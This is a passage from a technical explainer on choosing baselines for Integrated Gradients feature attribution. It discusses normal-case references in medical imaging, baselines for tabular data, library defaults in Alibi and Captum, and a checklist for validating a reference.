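In medicine, a missing signal can be a symptom. Manometry, for example, records the pressure in a patient's oesophagus during a swallow, and several disorders show up as weak or absent pressure. An all-zero baseline therefore looks like a severe case. The region where the pressure is missing also matches the baseline, so IG attributes little or none of the diagnosis to it.

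Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, argue that the reference should be a normal version of the same patient's recording. To make one, they train a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. They adjust the patient's own code by gradient descent until the classifier gives the rebuilt image a 99% probability of being normal, or for at most 50 steps. The resulting image is the baseline for IG. In a second version, they average over 50 such images made from slightly different codes.

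They tested these baselines on manometry data, chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, and brain scans with tumours. The table shows how well the attributions identify the region marked as diseased, measured by AUC (higher is better).

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Ones | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Blurred input | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
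| Uniform noise | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 50 training images | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Normal case | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 normal cases | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The normal case helped most on manometry, which fits the argument, though only 80 recordings were available for the comparison. On the brain scans, an all-zero baseline did almost as well, because the tumours are mostly bright and black represents their absence reasonably well. On the X-rays, the normal case did worse than a constant image, and Geiger and colleagues report that the VAE sometimes failed to produce realistic X-rays.

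A baseline of ones did slightly worse than zeros on manometry, although it should do better if zeros fail because they look like disease. A recording with the highest possible pressure everywhere is no more normal than one with no pressure, so it is not enough for a baseline to differ from the symptom.

Using the normal case as the baseline also made the attributions more concentrated. On manometry, 73% of the attribution still fell outside the marked region, compared with 82% to 91% for the conventional baselines. Both measures assess how well the map agrees with medical specialists, but a classifier may use other parts of the image.

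A normal case fails every test of an uninformative baseline in the earlier sections. It contains most of the information about the patient's anatomy, and the classifier is almost certain of its class. If half of the recordings in the data were normal, a prediction of 99% normal would diverge from the class prior by 0.92 bits. But a doctor is likely to ask what makes this recording different from a healthy one, and comparing it with a normal case addresses that question.

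Other medical studies draw their references from the data, so their explanations make different comparisons. For a model that detects depression from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) used 40 random training samples and warned that the results may depend on the sample. Random samples from such data will normally include both depressed and healthy people, so the explanation compares a patient with the average participant. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (Lelièvre and Chen, 2024) used 32 samples per explanation for a model of brain scans, because activity in a resting brain is rarely zero.

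*BiPETE* (2025) predicts the risk of alcohol and substance use disorders from the codes in a patient's medical records. Its baseline replaces the codes with padding but keeps the timing of each visit. If frequent visits alone raise the predicted risk, the baseline prediction already includes that effect, so the method doesn't attribute it to the codes.

### Tables

In a table, zero can be an ordinary value. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a feature whose values 0, 1, 2 and 3 label four categories. Setting it to 0 selects the first category instead of removing the feature, and an average such as 1.5 is not a category.

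Haug and colleagues compared six kinds of baseline on five datasets: smartphone-style motion sensor data, credit card fraud, crime in US communities, spam emails, and criminal defendants (COMPAS). They used four attribution methods, including IG and DeepLIFT. Their deletion test replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured how far the F1 score fell. A larger fall means the attribution was better at finding features the model relies on, an ability they call discriminative power.

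The choice of baseline had a large effect on this score, and none was best everywhere. Four did well in general:

- a constant
- the expected value over a sample of training data
- the input with Gaussian noise added
- a blurred input, averaged over 1,000 random orders of the columns, because neighbouring columns in a table have no natural relationship

Uniform noise and the maximum distance baseline often did no better than random attributions. Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the closer they are to the data distribution. Uniform noise ignores how values are distributed within their range, and the maximum distance baseline can be an outlier.

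The constant baseline may have done well because Haug and colleagues standardised the continuous features to have an average of zero. If the constant was zero, it was also the average of those features. In the original units, a baseline of zero would mean an income of zero or an age of 0, and might have done much worse.

The Gaussian baseline's good result needs a different explanation. For a linear model, IG multiplies each weight by the difference between the input and the baseline. When the baseline is the input plus noise, this difference is random and averages zero, so only the typical size of the score is informative, because it grows with the size of the weight. Replacing a standardised feature with a large weight also tends to change the predictions most, which may explain the result. Haug and colleagues left out the threshold baseline of Izzo and colleagues because no open-source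 version was available.

### What the software does by default

Many users never choose a baseline and instead use their software's default. In the explanation library Alibi, IG sets every feature of the baseline to 0 unless the user specifies otherwise. Seldon's *IntegratedGradients*, the documentation page for this method, warns that a black baseline would be misleading for a model that distinguishes night from day.

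In the source code of Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, the gradient-based tool for language models does not set a baseline itself, but passes any baseline the user chooses to the underlying attribution method. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) kept the default for IG. For another method, it replaced every token number with 0. This is not the same as using an embedding of zeros, because token number 0 is the first token in the model's vocabulary, and its meaning can vary between models.

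Captum's tutorial *Llama2 LLM Attribution* sets the padding token to the end-of-sequence token. Anyone who then uses padding as a baseline is comparing the prompt with repeated end-of-sequence tokens.

### Checking a reference

The following steps work for any of these kinds of data and require only the model and some of its training data.

1. Write down the contrast to be explained, such as "this patient compared with a healthy one" or "this prompt compared with no prompt". Choose a candidate that represents the second half of the sentence, and decide what it should keep, such as the formatting of a prompt or the dates of visits.
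2. Run the model on the candidate and record the full output, not only the score of one class.
3. Compare that output with the class prior, using the KL divergence. A large divergence is a fault if the baseline is supposed to carry no information. For a normal-case baseline it is intended, but readers should know about it.
4. Measure how far the candidate is from its nearest neighbour in the training data, preferably in the model's internal features, and compare this with the usual distance between real examples. For text, also check whether the model met the token in training, and in what role.
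5. Repeat the explanation with a second reasonable reference and report both, along with the output at each baseline. Features that rank highly in both explanations depend less on the choice.

The choice of baseline can also change which attribution method ranks first. In the tests in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, the paper's own method came first with a zero baseline, scoring 0.345 compared with 0.254 for a rival called GIG. With the mean colour as the baseline, GIG came first, scoring 0.332 compared with 0.325 for the paper's method.

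For example, suppose a sentiment classifier gives a film review a logit of 3 for "positive", and both classes are equally common. If Sinha Roy and Kundu's figures for 100 tokens applied to this classifier as logits for "positive", the padding baseline would diverge from the prior by about 0.2 bits and the mask baseline by less than 0.001 bits. The attributions would sum to 1.88 with the padding baseline and 2.93 with the mask baseline. The padding explanation would leave out more than a third of the evidence for "positive", because the classifier already scores the padding as positive.
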